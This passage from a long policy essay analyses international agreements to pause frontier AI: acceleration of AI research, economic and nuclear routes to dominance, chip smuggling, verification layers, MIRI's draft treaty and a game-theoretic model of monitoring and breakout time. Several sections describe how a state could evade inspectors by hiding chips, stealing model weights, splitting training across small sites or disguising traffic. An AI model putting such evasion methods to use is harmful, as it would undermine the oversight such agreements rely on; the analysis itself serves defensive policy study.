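Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways an acceleration could end. AI might help with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however good AI becomes at that process. Other improvements have a natural limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can improve by only a factor of two.

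Chips may limit progress too. In 2024 OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, so a company with a million automated researchers might still lack the chips to run their experiments. Some algorithmic advances also help mainly in very large training runs, so developers would not get most of the benefit until someone built the data centres for those runs.

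METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. Two of the economists on the Cunningham paper had written in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Neither statement shows that bottlenecks are absent, since a bottleneck may not be detectable before it starts to limit progress.

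Forecasts of AI progress vary. In August 2025 a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. After METR's report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full automation of AI research less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

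### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country with a large lead in AI research would still have to turn that lead into power over other countries, and one way to do so would be through economic growth. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether the leading country could become so much richer than everyone else that it dominated them without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

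Its argument starts from the way economies have grown in recent history. When two countries grow at the same steady percentage, the richer one stays the same number of times richer. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth could itself speed up. Forethought uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Under this formula the larger economy always grows faster. In the example below, with invented values, the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, and k is 0.02. Growth in the first year is about 4% for the leader and 2% for the follower.

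| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 96% |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 25, so at best it describes the period before physical limits constrain growth. But it shows how a twofold lead could turn into dominance when both countries grow by the same formula.

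Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one large economy. A country with a quarter of world output, as the United States has, would fall behind a bloc of all the others unless its share rose above half. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

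A leading country would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought is much less sure that it could. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on techniques that American companies had developed. Rivals can train their own systems on the output of any model that is on sale, and can take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad, and they would compete with one another to do so. Much of the new machinery would then be in other countries, such as Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion, at some cost to its own income. Such a country might then make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a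 billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

Even on favourable assumptions, expanding the stock of machines and factories is slow compared with a software loop. Forethought guessed that this stock would take about a year to double after human-level AI arrived. In its example, a company that starts with $1 trillion of such capital needs nine doublings to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, but nine years at one a year. Forethought later judged fast doubling more plausible if an explosion in AI software came first.

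Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combined the research loop with the economic one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors led within six years to a "singularity", meaning growth without limit in the model. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread across tasks fast enough.

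Actual adoption has been far slower. Cunningham and colleagues note that nine in ten executives in a survey of more than 5,000 reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one reason the loops may diverge is that AI might improve quickly at "narrow" tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimising code, while the broad abilities that most businesses need lag behind. Local opposition also slows data-centre construction, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

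The economic route's visibility is its important feature for an AI agreement. Other governments would see the factories and the growth figures years before anyone reached 96% of world output. The gain could be enormous, but other governments would probably have a long time to respond.

### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Military power could offer a shorter route. Nuclear weapons are an obstacle, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack can inflict more damage than any conquest is worth. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think the central question about AI and world power is whether this "second-strike capability" will survive. According to 80,000 Hours, they had recently addressed it in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* when they discussed it with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez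 in November 2025.

A state that leads in AI could try to escape nuclear retaliation in three ways. It could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived its attack.

Submarines are the hardest target. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and by directing underwater drones. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through loudspeakers.

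Missing even one submarine could make the attack fail, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each.

Missiles on trucks look more exposed. The United States already gathers more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is well suited to sorting through them. But here too the defender can take cheap measures, such as driving the trucks faster, moving them under cloud or at night, hanging netting over roads and putting out decoys.

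Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible route. Bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-guided strikes, but the digital links from them to the missiles are still vulnerable. However, nobody can rehearse the attack on the real network, so a president would have to risk the country without being confident that it would work.

A technical lead may also give its holder less control over other countries than it expects. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and it lost to far weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

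#### The case against relying on deterrence

The opposing argument is that a wide enough gap in AI would change these odds. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether human-level AI would break the framework that has kept the superpowers from war. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could. He points out that a successful first strike on a rival's nuclear forces could begin and end a war between great powers within hours. A state might take years to develop the ability to carry out such a strike, but once it struck, nobody would have time to respond.

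Winter-Levy partly agrees, arguing that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, "windows of vulnerability" open, and those states may not notice. Rivals would have warning if a state covered the ocean floor with sensors or built a vast missile shield, but they might have none if it only got better at analysing data it already had. Detecting that kind of breakout could take longer than the breakout itself.

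He still expects friction in the fastest scenarios. Armed forces have to test new systems, rewrite doctrine and rehearse a plan with thousands of steps, without provoking an attack in the meantime. Superintelligence might shorten the planning, but the time a government takes to trust the plan would be harder to shorten.

The two sides disagree mainly about how certain an attacker could be of preventing retaliation, and how certain it would need to be. The technical case for deterrence is persuasive if the leading state is cautious, but less so if that state would accept losing a few cities or only wants its rival to doubt that retaliation would work. Nuclear weapons can deter threats to a state's survival, but they don't prevent an AI leader from taking its markets or stealing its secrets. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally don't have this protection.

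### A lag of four months

The spread of AI capabilities to rivals may limit the gain more than deterrence does. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His figures are an insider's impression rather than a measurement.

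The lag between companies' public models can understate the leader's real advantage. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any public model. The first had finished training in July, at least three months before METR's report. A rival four months behind Anthropic's public models could be seven months behind its private ones.

A short lag is reassuring if progress is steady, because a violator that gets four months ahead has only a temporary gain. The same lag produces a larger lead when progress speeds up, because the leader makes more progress in those four months. The table measures the lead in months of progress at the old pace, assuming that the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later.

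| Leader's pace | Capability gap from a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months |
| 2 times normal | 8 months |
| 10 times normal | 3 years 4 months |

At METR's estimate of the current pace, the gap is modest, and eight months' worth of progress seems unlikely to expose every submarine in the ocean. If progress became ten times faster, the follower would still be only four months behind, but the leader could have a system more than three years better. The danger would be that the leader could do something irreversible within those four months. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about companies and states, that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in effective power.

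The follower might also fail to accelerate, perhaps because it had fewer chips. If the leader moved at twice the normal pace while the follower kept to the normal pace, the gap would widen from four months to sixteen within a year.

Faster AI progress could itself slow the spread of AI knowledge. At present that knowledge leaks because thousands of people have it, change jobs and talk. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, since no human would need to know the secrets and it would be easier to stop AIs from leaking. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument assumes that the AIs would be secure and loyal. The July to November record at Anthropic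 gives some support to the idea that leaders will become more secretive as they speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster.

The open-model lag therefore reflects a period in which companies sell their best systems soon after building them and publish some of what they learn. It may be a poor guide to a breakout, because a party that broke out would be trying to keep its advantage.

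### The gain that leaders believe in

Since T is each party's own estimate, a government could defect for a gain that AI would never produce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes actual technological progress from beliefs about it, and treats both as causes of the risks that countries accept when they bring AI into their nuclear forces.

A leader needn't be confident of a decisive advantage to be tempted by one. Take C = 3, as in the earlier examples, and suppose that an unanswered breach is worth 50 if it brings a decisive advantage and 2 if it doesn't. Defection beats compliance when

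p × 50 + (1 − p) × 2 > 3

where p is the probability that the leader gives to the decisive advantage. The condition holds for any p above about 2%. So the arguments of Winter-Levy and Lalwani could be right, and a government could find them quite convincing, and it might still break the agreement because of its remaining doubt. Fear of retaliation or catastrophe would raise the threshold, but the sum shows how much persuasion a large imagined prize can withstand.

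A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in the "suicide region" that Tan described. It assumes that AGI would give its first owner a near-permanent monopoly. The reasoning is valid if both governments believe this, but the commentary gives no evidence that AGI would create such a monopoly, and repeating the claim as fact could help cause the race it warns against.

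But people who expect rapid acceleration don't always race. Amodei thought AI might soon be able to build its successor without human help, yet he said in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" given how close the competition was. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. Still, that is a small sacrifice compared with what a multi-year agreement would require, and a company doesn't fear conquest as a state does.

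Secrecy makes false beliefs harder to correct. Anthropic knows what METR found, and the American government could presumably ask. Officials in Beijing would see a published estimate of a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, with most of the supporting evidence removed, and would have to decide whether the missing evidence points to a modest gain or the beginning of a breakout.

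## Could a secret AI project succeed before it was detected?

Inspectors could replace some of that guesswork with evidence, but only if they found a breach before its gain became irreversible. A violator could run a covert project in a hidden data centre with undeclared chips, or expel the inspectors and race ahead openly in declared data centres. A covert project would probably take years, while an open one would be obvious within days and so would have to be fast.

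### What a violator needs

On either route, the violator needs chips, power, researchers and good algorithms. It may also want stolen model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because with them it could run the model without training it.

| Input | In a hidden data centre | In an open dash |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The violator must smuggle them, make them secretly or hold them back before signing, so sales records may show a gap | Already in place |
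| Power | New supply may show up in grid records or as heat | Already in place |
| Staff | Experts drop out of sight, and any of them might talk | Already at work, unless a pause has dispersed them |
| Algorithms | Almost no evidence | Almost no evidence |
| Stolen weights | The victim may notice the theft, but the copy is easy to hide | The same, though the violator may have good models of its own |

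Stealing a trained model could save a hidden project most of its training compute. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China had limited reason to steal AI until recently but that its motives were growing. The best models now help with hacking, and China had no way to test Anthropic's Mythos model except by stealing it. An agreement would strengthen the motive, because a stolen model is most useful to a project that is short of chips.

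### How many chips could a state hide?

American export controls already provide a test of chip tracking. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute appears in neither.

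The smugglers used simple methods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes sellers who set up shell companies abroad and labelled shipments as tea or toys. One seller reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. But getting chips past American export controls is easier than running them secretly for years in a country that has admitted inspectors. These figures therefore show how many chips a state might acquire, but not that it could hide them while using them.

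Inspectors would also need to know how many chips to expect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats this as an open question and tries to answer it by counting every chip China has obtained by any means. Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, so a 10% error could conceal 200,000 of them.

For *AI 2040*, the plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, the AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much AI compute China could hide. Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quote its estimate that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes competent American enforcement. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the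 start of 2029, so the hidden stock would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, before any allowance for detection. The project's staff disagreed about covert projects and call their uncertainty substantial.

Much of the risk comes from the year before the deal, when governments are negotiating and nobody is inspecting yet. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, then gives each state another 120 days to gather its chips into declared sites. A state that planned to cheat could therefore have about sixteen months to move chips before inspectors had a full count.

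#### How far would the hidden chips go?

In the branch of the AI Futures scenario where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. About 100 million, 200 times as many, are used for AI research elsewhere. One reader calculated that the hidden project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, compared with about 2030 in an unrestricted race. If progress were proportional to chips, the project would need 200 years to match one year of that race, so the scenario must assume that much of the project's progress comes from other sources, such as published algorithms.

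A project that lasts more than ten years would also wear out its hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario thought that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, the violator would have to smuggle in a second stock of chips and perhaps a third, and each round of smuggling would be another chance to catch it.

The violator would also have to hide the project's power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need up to 350 megawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. But newer chips need less power for the same computing, and the violator could split the H100s among a hundred sites of 3.5 megawatts each, which would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary factories.

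### What each check can see

Verification has to establish that known data centres are being used as their owners declare, and that no large unknown ones exist. States could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, using security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of these tools are still designs, and nobody has tested them against a state determined to defeat them.

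Chip production is the easiest stage to watch. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could count new chips as they leave its factories, but factory records don't cover chips that buyers already own or show where a chip goes after a dishonest buyer resells it.

If the agreement relied on security features inside the chips, inspectors would have to check those too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random 1 in 1,000 chips. If a violator slips n compromised chips into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is

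1 − 0.999ⁿ

Sampling at that rate has about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100 chips, a 63% chance for 1,000, and more than a 99% chance for 5,000. Training a large model in secret takes thousands of chips, so sampling would probably catch it. But stealing a model's weights might require compromising only one chip, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips and, with the right equipment, tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. But they can't see what happens at undeclared sites. Thorough inspection also poses the security risk that made interwar and Cold War governments refuse it.

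Satellites can spot construction, cooling equipment and heat, and electricity records can reveal a large new user, but neither shows what the chips at a site are computing. A violator could spread its training across many small sites, so tracking chips from the factory looks more promising than searching for secret buildings.

A chip could also use a secret digital key to prove roughly where it is, without a visit from an inspector. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and the owner of an existing chip could refuse the software update that adds the feature. Engineers could instead modify existing chips so that they can run models but not train them. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of suggested research, describes that work as partly under way.

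The cost of such hardware is uncertain. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security features that add 5% to the price of a chip, or 10% if two rival blocs each insist on supplying their own. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a manufacturer. At those prices, money looks like a smaller obstacle than the time needed to build a system both sides trust.

#### People who might talk

Whistleblowers could reveal what the chips are for, which satellites and sales records can't. But the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for fourteen and a half years before a defector provided convincing evidence of its weapons programme. If the programme employed an average of 10,000 people over that period, that is one such defector per 145,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would face less than a 1% chance of exposure each year. One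 case from a closed country is a poor basis for a forecast, but it is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone.

A government can also make leaks less likely. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the US National Security Agency responded to Edward Snowden's leaks by requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring staff for unusual behaviour. A covert project could use the same methods to stop whistleblowers. The wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos went further by cutting its staff off from the outside world, though Soviet spies still got in.

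Intelligence agencies can look for chips, staff and money at the same time, without the violator's cooperation. AI may make their work harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), from the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood the world with false information, making human sources more important. A hidden project could exploit this by planting false leads, which would lengthen the time between a first clue and evidence strong enough to act on.

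### The odds of discovery

Checks that are weak individually can be strong together. Suppose six independent checks each have a 3% chance per month of finding a hidden project. The chance that at least one finds it within n months is

1 − 0.97⁶ⁿ

The last row of the table adds a 30% chance that the project has a way of evading all six.

| Checks | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
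| One check | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| Six independent checks | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| Six checks with a possible shared blind spot | 47% | 62% | 69% |

All six checks could share a blind spot if they relied on the same registry of chips. Unregistered chips might then escape every check, and inspectors would have at most a 70% chance of finding the project, no matter how long they looked.

The possible blind spot also makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose a state initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is running a hidden project. If six independent checks find nothing for a year, the state should lower its estimate to 2.7%, but with the possible blind spot it should lower it only to 8.6%. In the earlier example where complying alone had a very bad payoff (S = −5), a state had to be 92% confident that its rival was complying before it would comply too. A year of finding nothing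 would raise its confidence to 97.3% if the checks were independent, but only to 91.4% with the possible blind spot.

Independent checks, even slow ones, would almost certainly catch a project that takes ten years, so its success depends mainly on whether all the checks share a blind spot. One new source of information would therefore do more to stop a long project than a second inspection team using the same records. The monthly chance of detection matters much more if a project takes only six months.

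Published estimates of these odds are scarce. The commenter who raised the problem of worn-out chips put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, in a world where governments had already dismantled the chip industry. If the risk of detection were constant over ten years, 70% would mean about 1% a month, or 11% in the first year. The commenter gave no calculation, so the estimate is a guess about spying in general rather than a measurement of any agency's record.

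### MIRI's draft agreement

Limits on compute need exact thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose very low ones in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

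The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, but larger clusters must be in monitored facilities.

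The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. The training times below assume that an H100 runs at half its rated speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 260 | 3 months | 250 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 500,000 | 1 hour | 7 weeks |
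| 2 million | 17 minutes | 12 days |

The protection is weaker for post-training. Sixteen chips would take four years to exceed the main limit but less than five months to exceed the post-training limit. A violator that stole a good model could therefore illegally improve it on hardware that no inspector would visit.

Scher and colleagues set the limits so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect algorithms to keep improving before any agreement takes effect, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model then than it does now. Some well-known models already exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would ban anyone from training it again, though people could still use it.

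Such a low limit is hard to enforce fully. At the 2025 price, 260 H100s would cost about $8 million, far less than the value of shipments that smugglers have already handled. But a breach of that size would yield a model only roughly as good as ones that anyone can already download. As long as the limit stayed far below the level that would be dangerous, inspectors could miss many small breaches and still catch a breakout.

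Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. They also warn that limits on training won't be enough once an AI can do much of AI research, because a violator could then make progress by running that AI, without any banned training. Inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. They wrote this a year before METR estimated that AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. If that estimate is right, an agreement signed now might need the more intrusive controls from the start.

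### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms threaten every compute limit. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. To keep the same level of safety, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by about seven times, about as much as two ordinary years of progress.

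The same trend would help a hidden project catch up. Suppose the project has one two-hundredth of the chips in open research, as in the AI Futures scenario, and can use every new algorithm. The time until its chips can do what the open researchers' chips could do at the start is

ln 200 / ln(yearly fall in the compute needed)

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Time to make up for a 200-fold shortage |
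|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 2.3 years |
| Threefold a year | 4.8 years |
| Half the threefold rate | 9.6 years |
| One-tenth of the threefold rate | 48 years |

The tenfold rate is the higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The last two rows reduce the rate on a logarithmic scale. The first of them uses half the threefold rate, the lowest that one commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario thought governments could achieve by regulating research. The last row is based on another commenter's claim that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. A small project would get little from that progress. The commenter gave no evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues made a weaker version of the same point.

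Estimates of how long a hidden project would need can differ by a factor of twenty under the same assumptions about chips and inspectors, depending on how much small projects benefit from new algorithms. If they get the full benefit, even good chip tracking will delay them by only a few years. Catching up will take many times longer than their chips last if they get only a tenth of it.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Approved training runs could use only methods on an agreed list, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. The restrictions would have less effect in countries that never signed. MIRI accepts that research there could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage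 in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with little compute many years.

#### Training across many sites

Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly, so companies put them in the same building. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets groups of chips at separate sites train independently and share updates only occasionally. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes an improved version in which the groups exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training during the exchange. Both changes mean the sites need less of the fast networking that would help reveal them.

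The company Prime Intellect had already used an open version of the original method to train a model with 10 billion parameters (weights). Today's frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions. The experiment shows that distributed training works, but not that a violator could use it to match a frontier model.

A violator could get around the smallest limits by splitting a run across several small clusters. Four clusters of 16 chips could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, if they lost no time to communication. MIRI's draft makes this illegal by counting chips as one cluster whenever they work together, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to notice the connection, and the violator could disguise it as ordinary internet traffic.

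### The open dash

A violator that broke the agreement openly could use all its declared chips from the first day. If China used all of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply it has, it could complete a training run a thousand times MIRI's limit in about twelve days.

After exceeding the limit, a violator would still need experiments, further training runs and time to turn the result into power before it achieved breakout. In the AI Futures scenario, the pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If a dash also took a year, the other parties would have the same nine-month response window as in the first timeline, and would need only days of it. A dash from that point would succeed only if the other parties couldn't agree on a response or couldn't make it work.

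Secret preparation might shorten a breakout from a year to months. A state could keep its research teams together under another name, test better algorithms on a few hundred chips and have the software ready before it expelled inspectors. None of this would require a large hidden data centre.

The parties could lengthen the breakout time, meaning the time a violator would need to build banned AI, by having fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition scrapped existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on strong verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time. The AI Futures plan even lets compute grow, and tries to slow algorithmic progress instead, because algorithms spread to hidden projects more easily than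 chips do. Critics call the extra chips "dry tinder" because a violator could quickly turn them to banned research if the agreement broke down.

Scrapping declared chips makes a hidden stock more valuable. A secret stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would equal 0.25% of a declared total of 200 million, but 25% if the parties cut that total to 2 million. In reply to a reader who proposed dismantling the industry, the AI Futures Project said that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under its own plan but might give a real one in a world without large data centres. It did not think it was obvious which plan was safer. The reader thought that states willing to destroy their own chip factories would be too afraid of AI to cheat and would be determined to stop others from cheating.

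A violator could also combine the two routes. The same reader pointed out that a small hidden project might first build an AI better than any legal one, then use it to plan how to seize a few percent of the declared chips. In the AI Futures scenario, 2% would be 4 million H100-equivalents, eight times the hidden stock. The other parties would see the seizure at once, but by then the violator would have the better AI, and much of the breakout time would have passed undetected.

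## How does the time to respond shrink as computing power grows?

In the earlier examples, the response window stayed fixed for the life of an agreement. It might shrink if the parties paused AI development but kept buying chips. A state that broke the pause in its third year would have far more compute than one that broke it in the first month, so it would need less time to build something dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper that Li Gan posted in November 2026, models this effect and how long a pause could survive it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

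### Why a later breakout is faster

In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind a leader. Both stop improving their AI when the leader's systems can do all software engineering, but they continue their safety research and their stocks of chips keep growing. The danger is that the follower secretly resumes development while the leader waits. Gan defines breakout time as the time the follower needs to pass the level at which the leader stopped.

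The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

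A follower that is six months behind needs more than six months to catch up, because it has to make the last part of its progress mostly through its own research. Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months, which implies that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion at the start.

Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The follower's own research therefore doubles in speed every year, while diffusion gets no faster. Doubling *a* in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.1. Gan's full model, in which the follower's compute also grows during the breakout, gives catch-up times of 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two.

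The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, so a government that compared only their best models would not notice that the leader had lost half its time to respond.

A detection standard that is adequate on the first day can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors take ten months to find a breach. The leader has two months to spare if the breach began at the start of the pause, but is more than a month too late if it began a year in. To prevent this, negotiators could tighten the standard on a schedule or end the pause sooner.

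The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the rate at which the window shrinks depends on them. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lead is only four, diffusion must account for 94% of the follower's progress at first, and the simple formula gives a window of 6.8 months after two years. If the lead is eight months, diffusion accounts for 58% at first and the window falls to 4.1 months, because extra chips help a follower more when it relies less on copying.

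### How much monitoring would deter a breach?

In Gan's game, inspectors find a secret project at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. A rate of 0.05 means one finding every 20 months on average. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw).

As before, a violator gets R if it is caught in time and T if it isn't, so on average a breach is worth

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

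Compliance is worth C. Each country pays for monitoring whether it cheats or not, so that cost drops out of the comparison. Compliance is at least as good as a breach if

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R)

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Gan builds the payoffs from a few chosen values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one of them breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So

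C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1

S is 0.6, slightly above the 0 used to complete the earlier payoff table, but it doesn't enter the monitoring condition. It affects only whether the other country would actually restart the race after a finding, and under Gan's payoffs it would.

With a window of 12 months, the condition holds if m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project and would have a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That chance is enough to deter cheating because the violator gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

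If deterrence at this level failed, perhaps because a government valued control more than its rival had assumed, that government's attempt to break out would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the parties would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

### What the parties would pay

More monitoring costs more, and a country will pay no more than it gains from the agreement, which is C − R. If each unit of m costs it an amount η, the most monitoring it will accept is

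m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27. Each country then accepts at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Putting the two limits together gives the shortest window in which an agreement can work:

w ≥ η × ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / (C − R) = 27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.89 months

The window starts at 12 months, so the agreement can begin. It becomes more expensive to police as the pause goes on.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
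|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
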